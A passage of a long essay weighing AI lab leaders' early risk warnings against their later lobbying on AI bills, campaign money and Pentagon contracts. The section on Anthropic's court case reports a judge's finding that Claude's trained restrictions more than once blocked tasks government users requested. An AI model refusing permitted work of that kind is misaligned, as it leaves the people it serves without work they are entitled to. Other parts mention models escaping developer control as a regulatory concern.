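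Musk also has more power than he claims. When he told The Economist, "Even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't," he could have ended the contract for Anthropic's use of Colossus 1 with 90 days' notice.

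## Testimony, lobbying and campaign money on AI regulation

Altman and Musk first asked for AI regulation when no legislature was close to passing any, so they gave up nothing by asking. Since then, lawmakers in Washington, Brussels and several American states have written bills that would bind their companies, and the companies have had to take positions on particular clauses. Those positions are better evidence than speeches of whether Altman and Musk still support the kind of regulation they asked for.

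### Altman in Washington, OpenAI in Brussels

On May 16, 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that government intervention would be critical. He proposed an American or global agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards", according to Cheddar's *ChatGPT's chief testifies before Congress*. He also wanted models tested for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves out of their developer's control, and audited by independent experts.

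A licensing agency would go further than the checkpoints in Altman's 2015 blog post, because it could forbid a company to operate at all. GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023) reported that he also said oversight should concentrate on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, so he was asking for a rule that would bind his own company.

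A month later, *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) showed from European Commission documents that OpenAI had been asking for weaker rules in Europe. The EU was then drafting its AI Act, which puts heavier duties on "high-risk" systems. In a September 2022 paper to officials, OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not high-risk in themselves, even if customers could use them in high-risk ways. The text that the European Parliament approved included some of the changes OpenAI wanted.

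This does not prove that Altman said one thing in public and another in private, although people often cite it as proof. OpenAI sent the paper eight months before the Senate hearing, and GPT-3 was far less capable than the systems Altman wanted to license. A person could consistently want strict rules for the most powerful models and light ones for GPT-3. Altman's own behavior in May 2023 is harder to excuse. Eight days after he asked the Senate for a licensing agency, reporters in London quoted him as saying that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. He withdrew the threat within days.

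### The fight over SB 1047

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers of these models would have to write a safety plan that gave "reasonable assurance" against a catastrophe. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would issue guidance and help enforce the rules, and the state could sue a developer before any harm occurred. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill's sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, and a coalition of industry associations opposed it.

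The bill came closer than any earlier American bill to what Altman wanted in 2015, but OpenAI opposed it in August 2024, after Wiener had dropped the proposed new agency and much of the enforcement that could occur before any harm. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that frontier AI safety should be left to the federal government. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, so leaving the state would not exempt them.

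Kwon's preference for federal law is compatible with Altman's earlier call for a national agency, but Kwon's warning about engineers leaving conflicts with Altman's earlier position. In 2015, Altman considered and dismissed nearly the same objection, that regulation would push AI development out of the country. Two former OpenAI researchers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote to California's leaders that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once it was actually proposed.

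On July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of a California Assembly committee that it could not support the bill as written but would do so if the legislature adopted all its amendments. It wanted to remove the proposed Frontier Model Division from the bill. Under its amendments, the state would no longer judge the content of safety plans, and could act before a catastrophe only if a company failed to publish or follow its plan, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If a catastrophe happened, courts would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the company was liable.

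The smaller requests also favored developers. Companies would get 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours. Whistleblower protections would no longer cover contractors, and a developer that had to withdraw a dangerous model could keep a few well-guarded copies instead of deleting it.

Anthropic's main reason was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its safety policy had proved ambiguous the first time the company applied it to a product, and regulators who had never built a frontier model might write bad practices into law. This is a serious argument, but liability works poorly against the dangers Anthropic was describing, because a company could not pay the damages from a large enough catastrophe, and nobody would be left to sue if everyone died.

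On August 21, 2024, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own version. The company thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. More than two years later, Amodei explained his part in a long post that 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) summarized. He had believed that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral. So he drafted several alternative designs, discussed them with the bill's sponsors, wrote most of the letter proposing amendments and telephoned the governor. Newsom still vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024.

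If Amodei's account is right, he weakened the bill to save it. The letters are consistent with that account, but they are equally consistent with Anthropic just wanting a lighter law. His call to the governor counts in his favor, because by then Anthropic had most of the concessions it was going to get and could have stayed silent.

Musk supported the bill more clearly than any other lab leader. On August 26, 2024, he wrote on X that it was a tough call and would upset some people, but that California should probably pass the bill. xAI was assembling its Memphis data center and would soon be training models above the bill's $100 million threshold, so the law would have applied to it. Musk was also suing OpenAI and may have enjoyed taking the opposite position on the bill. Google, like Meta, had written to Wiener with objections.

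### From licensing to "disastrous"

When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he said that the United States needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) called the testimony "worlds away" from what he had said two years before. Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be if America followed Europe and created a heavy-handed system in which the government had to approve AI in advance. Altman said that would be "disastrous".

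Cruz's question was loaded, since few witnesses would defend anything described as heavy-handed. But a license is a form of prior approval, and Altman did not say in his answer what kind of prior approval he still supported.

In 2015 he thought a little regulation was safe because American companies had a huge head start. In 2025 he told the senators that the lead over China was not large, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong model that January. If the lead had shrunk, it was reasonable for him to change his mind about how much regulation was safe. But that doesn't explain OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 in August 2024, when the lead still looked comfortable.

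OpenAI's written requests had moved in the same direction. In March 2025 it proposed to the White House that AI companies voluntarily share models with the federal government in return for relief from state laws. That August it asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed up to federal or European ones.

In September 2025, California passed SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, which supported SB 53, said afterwards that OpenAI had subpoenaed him, through its lawsuit with Musk, for private messages about the bill. OpenAI answered that it wanted to know who was funding groups that had sided with Musk in court. That was a legitimate question in the lawsuit, but answering it hardly required Calvin's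 messages about a state safety law.

OpenAI's record in 2026 is mixed. In April, WIRED reported that the company was backing an Illinois bill to shield frontier developers from liability for disasters such as mass deaths, provided they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill. In June, OpenAI proposed its own plan for federal regulation. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that the plan described how federal law would override state laws, known as preemption, in far more detail than the tests, danger thresholds and assessors the system would depend on.

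The table sets Altman's main proposals of 2015 beside what he and OpenAI did later.

| Altman's proposal in 2015 | What he said later | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| A new US agency to watch AI development | Asked for a licensing agency in 2023; called heavy-handed prior approval "disastrous" in 2025 | Proposed federal rules in 2026, with preemption the most developed part |
| Companies periodically show regulators what their systems can do | Supported independent audits in 2023 | Agreed in August 2024 to let federal testers examine its models, voluntarily |
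| Regulators require safeguards past a checkpoint | Supported required safety tests in 2023 | Opposed SB 1047; set its own thresholds |
| As little drag on innovation as possible | Wanted rules that do "not slow us down" in 2025 | Sought relief from state laws in 2025 |

Altman still wants some federal oversight of AI, as he did in 2015, but his proposals now rely less on compulsion.

### Musk's lawsuits and Google's two voices

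In December 2025 xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. It argued that the law exposed trade secrets and forced the company to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law. The next month xAI sued Colorado over a law meant to stop AI systems from discriminating in areas such as hiring and lending.

Neither law deals with catastrophic risk, so Musk can oppose both without contradicting his support for SB 1047. xAI made a similar distinction in Europe in July 2025, when it signed the safety chapter of the AI Act's code of practice and rejected the rest, calling parts of it harmful to innovation. That distinction is defensible and matches the exception for AI that Musk made when he spoke to the governors in 2017. His later retreat from favoring a regulator to favoring peer review between labs is a much bigger inconsistency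 than the lawsuits.

Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and the company's lobbyists have asked for different things. He has spoken for years about shared protocols and outside checks, most recently in his proposal for an American standards body. In March 2025 Google asked the White House to support federal preemption of state laws on frontier models and warned against broad disclosure requirements. Three months later the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to ban states from regulating AI for ten years.

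A preference for national rules would fit Hassabis's views if strong national rules existed, but in June 2025 Congress had none ready to replace the state rules that the proposed ban would have removed. The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1. Hassabis does not run Google's lobbying, so its filings are poor evidence of what he believes, but they do show how far his stated views influence the company.

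### Anthropic's public framework and its leaked bill

Anthropic moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI, at least in public. Amodei opposed the ten-year ban in The New York Times in June 2025, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September. The company still preferred federal law, but wrote that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It liked SB 53 because the bill relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

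In June 2026 Amodei said in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure was no longer enough. He wanted a regime modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for the dangers of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks.

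Amodei wrote that he had changed his position because the risks were now plain, whereas in 2023 and 2024 their form had been too unclear for detailed rules. His best example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had alarmed governments that spring. The 2024 letter supports his explanation, because in it Anthropic had conceded that enforcement before harm "might make sense in a more mature industry". He therefore changed his remedy for a reason Anthropic had stated two years earlier, which suggests an honest change of mind.

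The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research. Anthropic opposed any preemption of state law unless Congress enacted a regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Even then, it wanted Congress to override only narrow functions and courts to resolve doubts in favor of the states.

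By September a different text was circulating in Congress, a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had given to a small number of congressional offices. Politico published it on October 16. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft allowed the Commerce Department to stop a model only by persuading a federal court that the danger was foreseeable and imminent. The danger had to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and it had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model.

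Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an earlier version of that bill, the Great American AI Act, already provided for incident reports, whistleblower protection, independent verification organizations and a three-year limit on state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) had called the earlier version the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its preemption of state laws was so broad that the bill would do more harm than good as written.

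Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft was much weaker. The evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A court deciding whether to block a model would owe no deference to the government or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not mention the harm of leaving the model available. The Commerce Department could never set standards for what counted as safe. State legislatures and courts would also lose the power to suspend a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought the bill would probably make blocking a model harder than it is under existing law.

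Hashim gave the draft some credit. It handled security at AI companies, escaped models and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act did.

The draft also fell short of Anthropic's own framework. In June the company had warned about "evaluator shopping", in which labs pick the least demanding evaluator. It had suggested licensing evaluators, and having the government rate them and assign the best ones at random. The draft only required evaluators to register, and it let a lab pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. One of Anthropic's June options would also have let an agency seek a remedy whenever an evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, whereas the draft required the government to prove the danger itself.

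Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied, on October 18 or soon after the leak, that the draft translated the framework into legal language and left out some things the company wanted. He called the wording on preemption "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He mostly defended the draft on the power to block models, writing that courts should act quickly in an emergency but that stopping a model is a substantial power that needs protection against abuse. The damage thresholds came from California law.

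Cimino had compared the procedure to those for urgent workplace and chemical hazards. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that such hazards are ordinary, while a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He thought the government should be able to take a model down before arguing the case in court. Anthropic's June framework had offered something similar as an option for imminent catastrophic risks.

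Anthropic had grounds to fear political abuse, since the Trump administration had already used its power against the company. Hashim and Mowshowitz thought this fear had shaped the draft. That fear is a good reason to involve a court, but it does not explain why evaluators should certify themselves.

On December 7 Amodei took responsibility. He said that congressional offices had asked for the text, that his team should not have made it look like a complete bill, and that the preemption clause was too broad. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reported that, by his account, the team had gone beyond its intended task. He also said he had never read the text because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. For a serious attempt, he said, he would have spent weeks in Washington and read every word twice. He said he had read every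 word of SB 1047.

That is believable, but congressional staff could reasonably take a bill from Anthropic as a statement of what the company would accept, whether or not its chief executive had read it. Cimino had also defended several of the bill's main choices on their merits, which suggests they were not just drafting errors.

In the same post, Amodei promised to support mandatory testing and audits, outside evaluators with access like that of employees, and waiting periods to slow AI systems that improve their successors. He wanted federal rules to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). These commitments are specific enough to check against the bills Anthropic backs in 2027.

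### Lobbying and campaign money

The newer companies quickly increased their lobbying, according to federal disclosures. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Each spent roughly $3 million in 2025. These totals cover everything the companies discussed with the federal government, including chips, energy and contracts, so they are weak evidence of which side of a safety bill the money supported.

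The campaign money is much larger and its purpose is clearer. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and other technology investors launched Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million in commitments. It supports one light national standard and opposes state regulation. Brockman, who is OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million that year. The money was theirs, not OpenAI's, but Brockman had himself warned about AI risk, writing to Musk in 2018 that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies.

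The committee's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that regulates AI less strictly than Altman asked the Senate to in 2023. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and opposes broad preemption. Amodei has described this spending as a way to counter Leading the Future. An affiliated committee soon spent about $450,000 to help elect Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act. Yet later that year Anthropic circulated a draft bill for Congress that, by Hashim's account, would have overridden the act, and Bores was among the bill's critics.

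### Telling sincere support from self-interest

A company can support a law both because it fears the danger and because the law suits its business. If Congress required every frontier lab to publish regular risk reports, Anthropic would have to change little because it already publishes them, while less careful competitors would have to catch up. Supporting the law would be good for Anthropic's business even if Amodei's fear was sincere.

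Support for a law is better evidence of sincerity when the law would make the company do something it does not already do. By that standard, SB 53 was easy to endorse. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Musk's support for SB 1047 is better evidence, because xAI had not yet published a safety framework and would have had to write one.

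A stricter Massachusetts proposal would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that the proposal put Anthropic at odds with other large technology companies. Amodei says that Anthropic pushed for bills in Massachusetts, Florida, Tennessee, Utah and Louisiana that were stronger than SB 53. In its own safety policy, Anthropic commits to outside review only in some cases, so a requirement like the Massachusetts one would add to its obligations.

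Many people who attacked Amodei's December post accused him of using safety to suppress open models that compete with Anthropic's. The revenue and spending thresholds in the June framework weaken the broadest version of that accusation, because they exempt start-ups and would cover Anthropic itself. But they would also cover a large company that releases its models openly, and such a company would find a blocking order especially hard to obey because it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

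The best evidence of a company's consistency is its response to clauses that would let someone else overrule it. OpenAI supported audits and licensing in general terms, then opposed the first serious bill with penalties. In June, Anthropic asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, but its draft made that power very hard to use. A mandatory waiting period would be a harder test for Amodei than any disclosure law, because Anthropic would lose time to foreign competitors whenever it applied.

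## Government office and military work

Most early warners have only been able to ask governments to act. Musk, the one famous exception, spent about four months in government. A few less famous people who had worked on AI risk held posts in Washington and London. These cases are too few to show how state power affects people who warn about AI. Military contracts provide more evidence, because between 2024 and 2026 OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic all had to decide what soldiers could do with their models.

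### Musk in Washington

From January to the end of May 2025, Musk was the public face of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House group that cut federal staff and spending. Trump told Congress that Musk headed it, but a White House official told a court that Musk was only a senior adviser with no authority to make decisions. It is therefore hard to say which of DOGE's actions were his.

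DOGE's staff used AI eagerly and sometimes badly. ProPublica reported that a DOGE engineer wrote a program that used a language model to select Veterans Affairs contracts for cancellation. The model read only the opening pages of each contract and valued more than a thousand of them at $34 million each, although some were worth about $35,000. Reuters reported in May 2025 that Musk's team was also using Grok to analyze government data, which could have given xAI an advantage over its rivals. The Department of Homeland Security denied that DOGE had pushed its staff to use Grok. Nothing suggests that Musk designed these tools, and misreading contracts is far less serious than human extinction. Still, Musk had spent a decade telling others to be careful with AI, and people working for him used it carelessly.

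President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI came closest to the federal oversight Musk had asked for. It required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The Republican platform had promised this in July 2024, before Musk had any official role, so the decision was Trump's. There is no public sign that Musk objected or proposed a replacement.

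Musk may have had more influence on what happened to the US AI Safety Institute, the federal office that tests frontier models. DOGE was pushing agencies to cut probationary workers, and the institute had many of them because it was little more than a year old. In February 2025, Axios reported that the institute's parent agency was preparing to dismiss about 500 such workers. The agency dismissed about 70 in March, and the institute survived. In June, days after Musk left, the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The staff cuts were partly DOGE's policy, but the administration chose the new name and purpose. Nobody has shown that Musk singled out the institute or tried to protect it.

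Musk still worried about AI while in office, telling Joe Rogan in February 2025 that there was about a 20 percent chance of annihilation. He was also willing to use his influence on AI when his business was at stake. The Wall Street Journal reported that in May he tried to hold up an OpenAI data center deal in the United Arab Emirates unless it included xAI. In June he broke with Trump over a budget bill that then contained the ten-year ban on state AI laws, but his attacks were about spending.

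Musk apparently never tried to get an AI regulator, although he had better access to a president than any other early warner has had. He could fairly say that his job was to cut costs and that Trump had campaigned against AI rules. Those reasons would excuse him for failing to get a regulator, but they don't explain why he didn't try.

### Early warners as officials

Jason Matheny argued in a 2007 paper that even a small reduction in the risk of human extinction could be worth a great deal, because so many future lives depend on it. From 2015 to 2018 he directed IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies. There he asked program managers whether they would regret developing a technology if somebody stole it. He held White House posts on technology and national security in 2021 and 2022. His clearest influence on AI rules came after he left to run RAND. Politico reported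 in 2023 that RAND had helped draft the reporting requirements in Biden's executive order on AI.

Paul Christiano co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with Amodei. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent. In April 2024 he left Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Later that year the institute and its British counterpart tested new Anthropic and OpenAI models before release. This was similar to Altman's 2015 proposal that companies regularly show officials what their systems can do, but the companies took part voluntarily and the institute could not stop a release.

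In Britain, Dominic Cummings had written long blog posts about AI and other dangerous technologies, which he thought governments were too badly run to handle. As Boris Johnson's chief adviser from July 2019 to November 2020, he set up a data science team in Downing Street and pushed for an agency to fund risky research. Brexit and the pandemic took up most of his time, and his work there led to no rules on AI safety. The research agency now funds work on AI with mathematical safety guarantees, but its staff chose that project long after he left.

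Matheny and Christiano acted in office roughly as one would expect from their earlier writing, and Cummings did little about AI risk either way. None owned an AI company that regulation might have hurt, so their conduct is a poor guide to what Altman or Musk would do with the same power.

### What the weapons letters asked for

The most specific early commitment was the July 2015 letter on autonomous weapons. It opposed only offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control, such as an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet preset criteria. It explicitly exempted cruise missiles and drones for which people choose every target, and it said AI could make battlefields safer for civilians. A signatory could therefore sell translation software to the military, or even help plan an operation, without contradicting the letter.

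In July 2018, the Future of Life Institute organized a pledge that went further by covering the signatories' own conduct. Musk, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of lethal autonomous weapons, and DeepMind signed as an organization. Altman and Amodei were not among the prominent signatories of either text.

American policy does not forbid the weapons these people wanted to ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) says the Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Pentagon's rules require "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a commander can satisfy them by studying the situation and deciding to launch a weapon that then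 picks its own targets. A contract that lets the Pentagon use a model for any lawful purpose therefore allows, in principle, the kind of weapon the 2015 letter opposed. As of April 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no such weapon that used a frontier model.

### Google drops its weapons clause

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon analyze drone footage under Project Maven. Employees protested, several resigned, and the company decided not to renew the contract (Fortune, 2026). That June Google published AI principles in which it promised not to build weapons or other technology whose main purpose was to injure people. It said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

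Google deleted the weapons promise on February 4, 2025. Hassabis publicly defended the change in the post announcing the new principles, which he wrote with James Manyika. They pointed to global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. The 2015 letter had argued for a ban because of the same kind of competition, warning that a global arms race would be virtually inevitable if any major military power pushed ahead with such weapons.

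In late April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web quoted a clause saying the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But the contract gives Google no means of enforcing the clause. The Decoder reported that Google has no right to control or veto lawful government operations, and Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* reported that it must adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. According to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, more than 600 employees had urged the company to refuse all classified work because harmful uses might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them".

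Google did withdraw from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones in February 2026, after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal but exits $100 million drone swarm*. Hassabis may therefore still be keeping his 2018 pledge in a literal sense. But when he signed it, Google's principles also ruled out weapons work. Google now relies on the Pentagon to show restraint, and may never learn whether it does so on classified networks.

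### OpenAI and xAI

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" applications. The company then removed those words, as The Intercept noticed, but kept a rule against using its services to develop weapons or harm people. That December, it agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons company, on defenses against drones. By July 2025, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI each had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the military wanted an OpenAI tool with "minimal refusal rates", citing documents that The Intercept obtained by suing the government.

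Altman did not break any early pledge of his own by taking military work, but OpenAI abandoned a published rule within a couple of years. It did not argue that military AI had become less dangerous.

On February 27, 2026, hours after Trump banned Anthropic from federal work, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for classified use to the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines, including no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The contract language is weaker, barring the system from independently directing such weapons only where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". Since the department's policy requires human judgment but does not require a human to choose each target, the clause may prohibit very little.

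OpenAI has two answers to this. It says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes can't loosen it. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, concluded that this reading appears to be wrong, given the wording OpenAI had published and long-standing Supreme Court precedent. Even if OpenAI were right, it would only have frozen a policy that already permits autonomous weapons. Its better answer is that it runs the models on its own cloud servers, with its own safety filters and cleared staff watching, and does not install them on drones or other devices. That gives it more control than Google appears to have, though a model in the cloud could still choose targets for a connected drone.

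OpenAI also told the government it should not treat Anthropic as a security risk, and asked it to offer all labs the same terms. Within days, OpenAI had added clearer language against domestic surveillance to its deal. Altman admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

Musk's conduct is the hardest to reconcile with the weapons letters. xAI received its Pentagon award (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*) about a week after Grok called itself "MechaHitler". xAI accepted the "any lawful purpose" terms before Google did, and in August 2026 the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to its internal AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that SpaceX and xAI were competing in the drone swarm contest that Google withdrew from.

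In 2018 Musk promised not even to support the development of lethal autonomous weapons, and entering a contest for autonomous swarms comes very close to breaking that promise. It may not strictly have broken it, because a swarm that acts only on a commander's spoken orders could perhaps keep meaningful human control. Musk has not publicly explained how entering the contest fits with his promise.

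### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the relationship broke down and sets out the facts that neither side disputed. The terms for military users always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but they allowed many other uses, including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. With those terms in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

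In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Amodei explained why in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He thought the law on surveillance had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also thought that today's models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that proper guardrails didn't yet exist. But he wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and he had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable.

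Amodei wanted the Pentagon to wait until autonomous weapons were reliable and had proper oversight, which is a much weaker position than that of the 2015 letter. Its signatories wanted a ban because they feared an arms race in cheap autonomous weapons, and more reliable weapons would add to that fear.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, DW reported. The department's dispute with Anthropic was over who makes such decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei on February 24, 2026, that suppliers would never have a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, accused the company of wanting to approve operations. He said its leaders had stated in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an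 exception to either restriction. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

Michael's worry was reasonable up to a point, since no military wants to ask a supplier for permission during a battle. But the usual solution is to find another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon do that.

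Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a legal label for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the last compromise offered came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will".

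Anthropic refused, and on February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

The courts have disagreed. On August 27 Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it in public. She found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see, change or switch off Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. She also noted that on March 4, a day after Hegseth signed one of the designations, Michael had written to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s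 blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. It also noted that the restrictions trained into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

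Anthropic told Lin's court that the full measures could cost it 50 to 100 percent of its defense-related revenue and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. That was a projection by a company seeking relief, and Lin's March injunction blocked the widest bans. But Anthropic did lose military business. The Pentagon canceled its contracts with the company, and by September it was about to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Anthropic also benefited, as its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart on the weekend after Trump's ban. In a memo dated March 2, Michael accused the company of using the negotiations for publicity.

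Even so, this is the clearest evidence any frontier lab has given that it will accept a penalty to keep its commitments. Anthropic knew the penalty in advance and could have avoided it by signing terms that its competitors accepted. It was also defending restrictions it had already kept for two years. The only lab leader who refused the Pentagon's terms had not prominently signed the weapons letters, while Musk and Hassabis, who had, work for companies that accepted the terms.

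However, Anthropic defended only a narrow position. On February 24, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, it published the new safety policy that dropped its general promise to pause. It gave up this much broader limit on itself while defending, at great expense, two limits on a customer. It also wasn't resisting military AI in general. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), published a week after the ban, Amodei apologized for the tone of a leaked memo attacking the Pentagon and OpenAI, offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the transition, and wrote that Anthropic had "much more in common with the Department of War than we have differences".

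Amodei's own early concern, in 2015, was that a country might react dangerously if it expected a rival to hand military strategy to advanced AI. He was still writing about the subject in January 2026, when he said that powerful AI might help an attacker find nuclear submarines or blind the satellites that detect launches. But in October 2024 he had urged democracies to use AI to gain military superiority, which might frighten a nuclear rival into acting first. Anthropic sold the Pentagon tools for operational planning, and in his public statements on the dispute, Amodei has not discussed how to keep such a rival from panicking.

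## The calls to slow down in autumn 2026 and what the companies did next

On September 12, 2026, while Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. Altman, Hassabis and Musk publicly agreed the same day. The warning concerned models that the four men's own companies were building at the time, so readers can compare what they said with what the companies did over the next three months. Many of the early warnings are hard to test this way because they concerned machines that were still far off or asked other people to act.
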